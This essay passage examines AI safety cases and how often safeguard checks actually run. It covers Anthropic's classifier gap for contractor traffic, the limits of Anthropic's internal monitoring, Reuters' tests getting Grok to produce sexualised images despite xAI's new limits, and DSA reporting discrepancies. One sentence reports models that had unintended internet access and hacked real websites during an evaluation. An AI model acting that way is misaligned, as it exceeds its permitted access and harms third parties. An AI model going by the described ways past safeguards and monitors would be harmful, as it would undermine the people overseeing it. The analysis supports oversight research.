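The Nimrod case can't show how often AI safety cases go wrong, since it concerns one document, which investigators examined only because an aircraft had crashed. The 40 per cent figure for open hazards also isn't comparable with a coverage figure, because an open hazard is an unresolved question about a design, while an unread PDF is one missing result. Software can count missing results on every request, which should make them much harder to overlook. But AI developers, unlike engineers dealing with a fuel leak, also face attackers who will look for a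 route that nobody checks.

### How much harm gets through

A safety case has to combine coverage with accuracy, and a short formula does this:

share of harmful outputs that get through = (1 − c) + c(1 − r)

Here c is coverage, the share of outputs that the check reads, and r is the share of harmful outputs that it catches when it reads them. The first term counts the harmful outputs that the check never reads, and the second counts those it reads but misses. For a check that catches 95 per cent:

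| Coverage | Never read | Read but missed | Total that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 90% | 10% | 4.5% | 14.5% |
| 70% | 30% | 3.5% | 33.5% |
| 40% | 60% | 2% | 62% |

At 70 per cent coverage, nearly seven times as much harm gets through as at full coverage. A better classifier would barely help, since even with a perfect one, 30 per cent would get through unchecked. Coverage matters less with a weaker classifier. Llama Guard 3 caught 54 per cent in the test described earlier. At that rate, 46 per cent would get through at full coverage and 62 per cent at 70 per cent coverage.

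The formula assumes that the system blocks everything the check catches, and that coverage is measured as a share of whole outputs, not characters. It also assumes that harmful outputs are no more common among unchecked outputs than among checked ones, which is often wrong.

Suppose the bank's assistant sends 10,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful, and the check reads 7,000. If the harmful replies are spread evenly, the check reads 70 of them and misses 3.5 on average, so 33.5 get through. If instead 60 of the 100 are among the 3,000 unchecked replies, the check reads 40 and misses two on average, so 62 get through. Coverage is still 70 per cent, but as many harmful replies get through as at 40 per cent coverage in the table. If all 100 were among the unchecked replies, all of them would get through.

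Harmful requests can concentrate in this way because attackers look for gaps and tell each other about them. Some attacks also create a gap, such as a message long enough to exceed a filter's size limit. Even without an attacker, content a filter can't read may be riskier than average. For example, the bank's PDFs might contain more personal data than its replies.

The formula can also overestimate the risk. It would do so if the bank skipped the check only for standard greetings that its staff had written, because almost all the harmful replies would then be among the checked ones.

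The safety case therefore needs the share of *harmful* outputs that the check read. No log contains this number, because nobody knows which of the unchecked outputs were harmful. The bank could estimate it by running the check later on a random sample of the replies it skipped.

### A published case for AI safeguards

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote a case for an imaginary developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm, for instance by writing a computer virus. The main claims are:

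- **C0:** The assistant doesn't raise the risk above a set threshold.
- **C1:** The only way it could do so is by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
- **C2:** If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, the risk from that route stays below the threshold.
- **C3:** The safeguards will stay in place and keep working for as long as the assistant is available.

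The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, verifies users' identities, runs classifiers on requests and replies, bans repeat offenders, pays people who report ways around the safeguards, and fixes those weaknesses every 24 hours.

To test its safeguards, the developer pays a red team, a group of people who try to get harmful requests past them. The test produces a curve for each member showing how many requests they got answered after a given amount of effort. This measures how long the safeguards delay an attacker, which is more informative than a pass or fail.

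A mathematical model then converts time into risk:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Experts estimate *a*, the number of people who try each year, and *D*, the damage if one succeeds. The function *f(t)* describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and *p(t)* is the chance of success after spending time *t*. The integral is the average chance of success per attempt. The developer calculates the risk with the safeguarded assistant and subtracts the risk without an assistant.

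Safeguards lower the risk by making the same progress take longer. Suppose a novice needs answers to 100 requests and could get ten a day from an unprotected model, finishing in ten days. If the red team's results suggest that evading the safeguards would add 60 days, the novice needs 70 days for the same chance of success, and many novices would give up before then.

After launch, the red team keeps working, searching the internet and even black markets for new attacks, and the developer updates its estimate with the results. If the estimated risk is heading above the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

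Clymer and colleagues tested this one-month deadline by simulating a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to turn answers into a weapon, so a month would be fast enough. They acknowledge that the deadline is arbitrary and would be far too long for harm that takes only days. They also call the risk model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

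The case assumes in three places that the checks run. First, it describes an input classifier that "is run on every request". Second, it treats the safeguards in the red team's test as representative of, or slightly weaker than, the ones real users face. The only difference it lists is how often the developer fixes weaknesses. If the classifier ran on all of the red team's requests but only 70 per cent of everyone else's, the test would make the live system look much safer than it was.

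The third place is C3, where the evidence is the developer's own procedures and a judgment that nobody outside the company is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. That evidence doesn't cover an engineer inside the company switching them off by accident.

Check records could fill this gap. The developer could add a claim under C3 that the classifiers completed on at least, say, 99.9 per cent of requests on every route into the model, and support it with daily counts. The counts would also protect the one-month deadline, which starts only when the developer notices a problem, because the red team might never notice an outage on a route it doesn't use.

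### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic publishes risk reports that work much like safety cases. The February 2026 report covers classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it lists exemptions for some users. Anthropic was willing to exempt any number of users with authorised access to highly sensitive information, and other exemptions covered "a few hundred total users". The number of exempt users doesn't show what share of traffic went unchecked, because one laboratory could send more requests than thousands of ordinary customers.

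The report also covers the case where the classifiers on the model's replies go down and the model keeps answering harmful questions. Anthropic would treat this as somewhat worse than a period in which attackers had a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any question. It expected such periods to be rare. It regularly sent identical test prompts through Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own platform, and verified that all three blocked the same content. It rated the risk "very low but not negligible".

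At that time, the classifiers had been off for months on a route the report hadn't considered. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports Anthropic's August disclosure that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers didn't run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, often without screening that could have stopped even a less sophisticated attacker.

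A setting meant only for internal use caused the gap by turning off both blocking and logging, so nobody could have found it by searching the classifiers' logs for failures. Comparing the logs with a list of routes that should have produced results might have revealed it, but sending test prompts through three other platforms presumably could not have.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

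This is fairly reassuring, although Claude Sonnet 5 may have missed some harmful requests. Anthropic still raised its rating for February from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

As with the bank's PDFs, a high overall coverage figure could have hidden this gap, so a developer needs to report coverage for each route, with exempt users on a separate line.

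Anthropic has also disclosed how much of its internal traffic it monitors for signs that a model is misbehaving. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), two monitors read this traffic after the fact, at sampling rates that vary with its type. One reads all the output that models produce with extended reasoning in common agent software. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had expanded this monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use. An outsider can't put "most" into the formula, because it could mean 51 per cent or 99 per cent.

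Even high coverage wouldn't show that the checks catch serious misbehavior. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) doubts that Anthropic's monitoring would catch a seriously misbehaving model. He points out that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, and hacked real websites in three incidents, before a large retrospective review found the problem.

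Anthropic has at least published information about its safeguards that outsiders can criticise. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable, so Anthropic's record may look worse than others' partly because it is public.

### Safety or paperwork

Engineers have argued for decades about whether safety cases prevent accidents or mainly produce documents. Supporters contrast them with the detailed rules that British workplaces followed before 1974. The government wrote those rules in response to past accidents, and they couldn't keep up with new technology. Under a safety case, the company that runs a system must instead identify its dangers and explain how it controls them. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry under the judge Lord Cullen led Britain to require safety cases offshore.

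This reasoning applies well to AI, which changes faster than most regulators can write rules. A rule requiring a content filter wouldn't have helped with Anthropic's contractors, since Anthropic had one.

The critics' evidence is mostly about how companies write safety cases in practice. Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases had produced "a culture of 'paper safety' at the expense of real safety". Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote long reports, and auditors checked the process instead of the content. Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints in an inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector testified that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

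The problem persisted after the Nimrod reforms. The Military Aviation Authority, created in response to the review, found that safety cases too often contained evidence but no clear argument connecting it to the claim. A bank that gave its regulator ten million signed check records without an explanation would make the same mistake.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases "invaluable" and recommended that the ministry keep them, but make them shorter and have its own people write them. He wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" so that authors would look for dangers instead of assuming the system was safe. He argues from what inquiries found rather than from a comparison of accident rates with and without safety cases, so his evidence is stronger on how they fail than on how many accidents they prevent.

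The early evidence from AI is similarly mixed. Thezvi was sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports at first, but changed his mind because they revealed so much that the company didn't have to disclose. He also complains that in the August report Anthropic sometimes concedes an objection but leaves its conclusion unchanged. In 2008 Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, warned of a related habit he called the "apologetic safety case", in which the writers admit that something doesn't quite work and then explain why it's fine.

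Kelly also stressed that people need the skill to challenge a safety case as well as to write one. Outsiders have begun to do this for AI. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined part of Anthropic's February report using non-public evidence, including an internal review and some monitoring results. But The Next Web notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can demand an outside review of the reports, hadn't asked for one in August.

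Both sides of the dispute would probably accept a short case that states what would prove it wrong. Kelly and his colleague John McDermid recommend arguing that "the risks are controlled", rather than that the system is safe, and listing what still needs fixing. For personal data, the bank could write: "Last month the check covered every reply but no attachments. The assistant will not send attachments until developers fix this. If the check completes on fewer than 99.9 per cent of replies in any week, this case no longer holds, and the bank will review it within two days." A board member could understand this in a minute, and an auditor could test it against the records.

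## False claims about safeguards, and how tests and law expose them

The bank's safety case is useful only if the figures in it are true. Outsiders can sometimes check them by comparing two records a company made of the same work, or by testing the product themselves. If a claim looks false, a regulator may take the company to court. Much of the evidence comes from online platforms, which were making claims about automated moderation well before AI companies began selling guardrails.

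### A public record of moderation decisions

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform that removes a post or suspends an account must write a statement of reasons. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the statement includes the type of restriction, its grounds and the facts behind it. The platform also sends a copy, without personal data, to a public database that the Commission opened in September 2023. Each entry shows whether software detected the content and whether the decision to restrict it was fully, partially or not automated.

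The largest platforms also publish transparency reports, which give totals for the same kind of work, so the two records should roughly agree. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, compared them using all 353 million entries that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. They found several contradictions about automation:

| Platform | Transparency report | Database |
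|---|---|---|
| X | 74.3% of actions on accounts and 36.5% of actions on content automated | No automation in any entry |
| Facebook | 93.9% of removals automatic | No fully automated decisions |
| Instagram | 98.4% of removals automatic | No fully automated decisions |
| TikTok | 45% of removals automatic, excluding ads | 95% automatic |
| LinkedIn | 99% automatic | 85% automatic |

X's entries are the hardest to believe. In all of its roughly 466,000 entries, X recorded that it had acted on the day the content appeared, without help from software. Human moderators could hardly be that fast every time, and X stated in its own report that its models sometimes acted on content automatically.

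Other contradictions may be matters of definition. The figures for Facebook and Instagram agree if "automatic" includes partially automated decisions. Meta, which owns both, may have chosen "partially" because its staff check the software's accuracy. Trujillo and colleagues disagree with that choice because no human takes part in individual removals. The periods also overlapped only partly, since Meta's reports ended on 30 September 2023, a few days after the database opened.

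At least one contradiction was probably an honest mistake. Snapchat recorded hundreds of notices from "Trusted Flaggers" before the EU had given anyone that official status, but Snapchat had its own programme with the same name.

### The same comparison after the EU standardised the reports

In July 2025, the Commission introduced common templates for transparency reports. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, then compared the first reports in the new format with 630 million database entries from the same six months. The table shows how many times each platform acted on its own initiative against content that broke its rules:

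| Platform | Transparency report | Database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.81 million | 183.87 million |
| Instagram | 55.92 million | 53.09 million |
| Pinterest | 184.34 million | 168.57 million |
| TikTok | 258.69 million | 169.18 million |
| Snapchat | 19.79 million | 0.69 million |
| LinkedIn | 4.01 million | 0.15 million |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 29.95 million | 0.17 million |
| X | 20.87 million | None |

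YouTube reported more than 170 times as many actions as it entered in the database. X entered none of its 20.87 million actions because it used the database only for content it classed as illegal. It marked nearly all the entries it did make as free of automation, and it submitted nothing on 52 days.

Two records can have similar totals and still disagree. For YouTube's ads, the report and the database both contained about 48 or 49 million actions, but the study's measure of the difference implies that the share of actions involving automation differed by more than 40 percentage points. Different ways of counting actions can't easily explain that gap.

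The new reports also contain a reassuring number that means little. YouTube gave the accuracy of its automated moderation of users' content as 98.9 per cent, and its recall (the share of violations that the software catches) as 0.15 per cent. These can both be true if violations are rare, because software that flags almost nothing will then be right about almost everything. A reader who saw only the accuracy would think the system worked very well. Trujillo and colleagues aren't sure how to interpret YouTube's accuracy figure, which was 99.96 per cent for ads.

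Their 2026 study doesn't include any responses from the platforms about these discrepancies. Some platforms had partly explained them in their own reports. LinkedIn and Pinterest, for example, said they classify content that breaks both the law and their rules only as a breach of their rules. This could explain why illegal content rarely appears in their figures, but not why LinkedIn's totals differ so much.

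The researchers can't tell which record is closer to the truth. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, had the same difficulty with Instagram's account terminations. In one period, Instagram's report listed 18.0 million and the database listed 12.6 million. In the next, the report listed 18.5 million and the database 23.7 million. A company hiding moderation from one record would presumably leave it out each time, so the reversal looks more like confusion than concealment. Part of the problem may be that Instagram called the actions "terminations" in one place and "restrictions" in the other.

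Even a perfect database would have limited value for measuring coverage, because it contains only restrictions. A post has no entry if a filter read it and found nothing, or if the filter crashed and never read it. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, looked for changes in moderation around the 2024 European elections in 1.58 billion entries and found no meaningful ones. They couldn't determine whether the platforms had changed nothing or had made changes that the database didn't show.

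### Audits of the platforms

The largest platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor rates compliance with each legal duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a single negative makes the overall opinion negative. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) suggests that these audits could fill an important gap, since nothing in the DSA ensures that a platform's report matches its database entries.

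But the EU deliberately left auditors to choose most of their own methods and standards, so a platform might pass with one firm and fail with another. Large auditing firms objected to this freedom during the public consultation, arguing that it would make platforms harder to compare and could weaken the auditors' independence.

X's first audit shows both the value of the audit system and a weakness in it. The auditor, FTI Consulting, gave X's transparency report a negative conclusion, partly because it omitted possible error rates and safeguards for automated moderation. X promised in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) to update the next edition, then changed auditors. The DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) notes that FTI had been unusually critical. X may have had other reasons to switch, but auditors who depend on platforms for repeat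 business could still conclude that criticism might lose them clients.

Across all the audited platforms, negative conclusions fell from 11 to 6 per cent in the second year, according to Gjorgjiev (2026). That could mean platforms improved or auditors became more lenient.

### Testing Grok's new limits

Journalists can test some claims without seeing any records. In January 2026, people were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women and children in photos. On 9 January, xAI limited image generation on the social network X to paying subscribers, but Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the standalone Grok app still let people generate images without paying.

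On 14 January, X announced "technological measures" to stop "the Grok account" from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothes. This is the public account that replies to posts on X. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) described the change more broadly, saying it stopped people from making such images with the chatbot. Many readers probably understood the announcement the same way.

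Nine Reuters journalists tested the chatbot. dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, describes how six men and three women uploaded ordinary clothed photos of themselves and asked Grok to undress them or put them in provocative poses. They often added that the person in the photo hadn't agreed, was vulnerable or would be humiliated. The results of Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) were:

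| Round | Requests | Sexualised images produced |
|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 January | 55 | 45 (82%) |
| Follow-up, published by 3 February | 43 | 29 (67%) |

In 31 of the 45 cases in the first round, Grok had received a warning that the person was vulnerable. The first round began on the day of X's announcement, so an incomplete rollout of the new measures might explain its results, but not those of the second round. The fall from 82 to 67 per cent could be chance in samples this small. Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images* adds that systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests.

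The Independent reports that X and xAI didn't address Reuters' detailed questions, and that xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies". A more careful company could have pointed out that its claim concerned the public account, which was no longer producing as many of these images. Even that narrower claim may have been wrong, because MediaNama, an Indian news site, saw the public account undressing women while image editing was restricted to paying users. This would contradict the claim if it happened after 14 January.

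These figures describe Grok in early 2026, on prompts that reporters chose to probe a known weakness. They don't show how often ordinary users got such images, or how Grok behaves now.

### What an outside test can show about a check

Reuters' tests refuted the broad version of the claim, since one prohibited image is enough to disprove "Grok can't do this". They couldn't show why the safeguards failed, because several possible causes look the same to a user. xAI may never have connected a check to the private chatbot, or a check may have run but misjudged the photo, timed out and let the image through, or found the problem without blocking anything.

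A refusal is just as ambiguous. The rival chatbots may have refused because a filter blocked the request or because the models were trained to decline it, in which case the filter could have been off.

Tests also often miss rare failures. If Grok had refused all 55 requests, its true failure rate on prompts like those could still have been about 5 per cent. Suppose the bank's personal-data check skips one reply in 1,000 at random. An outsider would need to send about 3,000 test messages to have a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one unchecked reply. They would notice the missing check only if that reply contained personal data.

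Antivirus makers use a test file to distinguish a check that didn't run from one that ran and missed something. The EICAR test file is a harmless string of 68 characters that every working scanner should report. If a scanner doesn't report it, the scanner probably never read the file. The bank could agree on a made-up account number that its personal-data check must always flag. An auditor who hid that number in a PDF would discover on the first try that nothing was reading attachments. The auditor could also ask for the bank's record of the test to see whether the check was marked "skipped" or falsely marked "completed".

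### NGL and Aylo

In the United States, a false claim about moderation can be illegal as a deceptive business practice. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used this argument against two companies. Both settled, so no court has ruled on the allegations.

NGL Labs ran an app that let teenagers receive anonymous messages. According to the FTC, the company called it a "safe space for teens" and advertised "world class AI content moderation" against cyberbullying. In July 2024, the FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney alleged that these claims were false. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the complaint alleged that explicit and bullying messages got past the filter.

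Much of the evidence came from outside the company. *FTC Introduces Novel Ban in Its Settlement with NGL Labs*, a legal commentary, mentions complaints from parents and teachers about threatening and sexually explicit messages. It also mentions media outlets that tried the app and found that the content it supposedly filtered was rampant. The lawsuit alleged that NGL changed neither its AI nor its marketing in response. NGL and two founders agreed to pay $5 million and to stop offering the app to anyone under 18, according to ICPEN, a network of consumer protection agencies. The case also included allegations about fake messages and unclear subscription charges, so the $5 million was not for the AI claim alone.

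Aylo, Pornhub's owner, settled with the FTC and the state of Utah in September 2025. The FTC alleged that Aylo had done little to block tens of thousands of videos and photos showing child sexual abuse or people who hadn't consented, while telling users that it strictly prohibited such material. The campaign group NCOSE highlights the allegation that Aylo failed to review videos users had flagged (*FTC Holds Pornhub Accountable for “Misleading Users” About Child Sexual Abuse Material*, 2025).

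The proposed order requires Aylo to set up a programme to keep such material off its sites. GRC Report's *Adult Website Operators Face FTC & Utah Crackdown* puts the penalty at $15 million, with $5 million payable to Utah and the rest due only if Aylo breaks the order. According to All Global News' *Pornhub Settlement*, Aylo maintained that the settlement mainly strengthened measures it already had.

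Techdirt's *The FTC’s Settlement With Aylo* objects that the FTC is treating imperfect moderation as deception. No filter catches everything, so this theory could make any platform with a published policy liable and let the government pressure platforms over what they allow. The worry is reasonable, especially for a case like NGL's, where the dispute was largely about how well a filter worked. It's weaker for the flagged videos, because a company that never looks at a video hasn't checked it, which is different from a reviewer watching it and misjudging it. Records of which checks ran would help an honest company prove that its failures were errors in checks it had actually done.

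### Which laws apply to claims about safety checks

No single law covers every false statement about a safeguard. Four kinds are relevant here, and none of them requires an AI company to give users a report on the checks for each request:

| Law | Who it covers | What it requires | How close it comes to a report for each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Online platforms | A statement of reasons for each restriction | One per restriction, and none for content that passes |
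| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful AI models | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it | Covers public statements, not requests |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | Automatic logs of relevant events | Logs could include each request, but users don't receive them |
| Consumer protection law | Most businesses that sell to consumers | No misleading claims | Applies only if the company makes a claim |

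California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, bars false statements about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That ban could cover a false claim about a bioweapons filter, but not one about Grok's image editing or the bank's personal-data check. The law also bars large developers from making false statements about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek.

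The law makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This could matter in a case like Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which rated a risk as very low while the company's classifiers were off for its contractors, apparently without the authors' knowledge. The exception may reward developers who don't look for gaps. But a court might find it unreasonable for a developer to claim that a filter covers all traffic if it never counted the traffic.

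The AI Act's logging duty bears more directly on check records. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. Companies generally have to keep these logs for at least six months. The Act doesn't list safety checks among the events to be recorded, although a filter timeout would arguably count. It specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where the log must include the start and end of each use.

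These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the change to 27 July 2026. According to the trade body Leaseurope, the duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products. The bank's assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk while it only answers questions about fees, but it would if the bank let it assess whether a customer could have a mortgage.

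Consumer law has the widest reach, and a claim can violate it without being literally false. The FTC considers the overall impression a claim leaves on a reasonable customer, and EU law also prohibits presenting accurate information deceptively. A label such as "No violations found" on a reply whose checks had all crashed could therefore be illegal. In the US, banking regulators, not the FTC, would enforce similar rules against a bank.

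But consumer law mostly punishes companies for misleading claims and seldom requires them to describe their safeguards. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but the bank has no such duty for its assistant. Its lawyers might well advise it to remove every mention of safety checks from its website, which would lower its legal risk and leave customers knowing even less.
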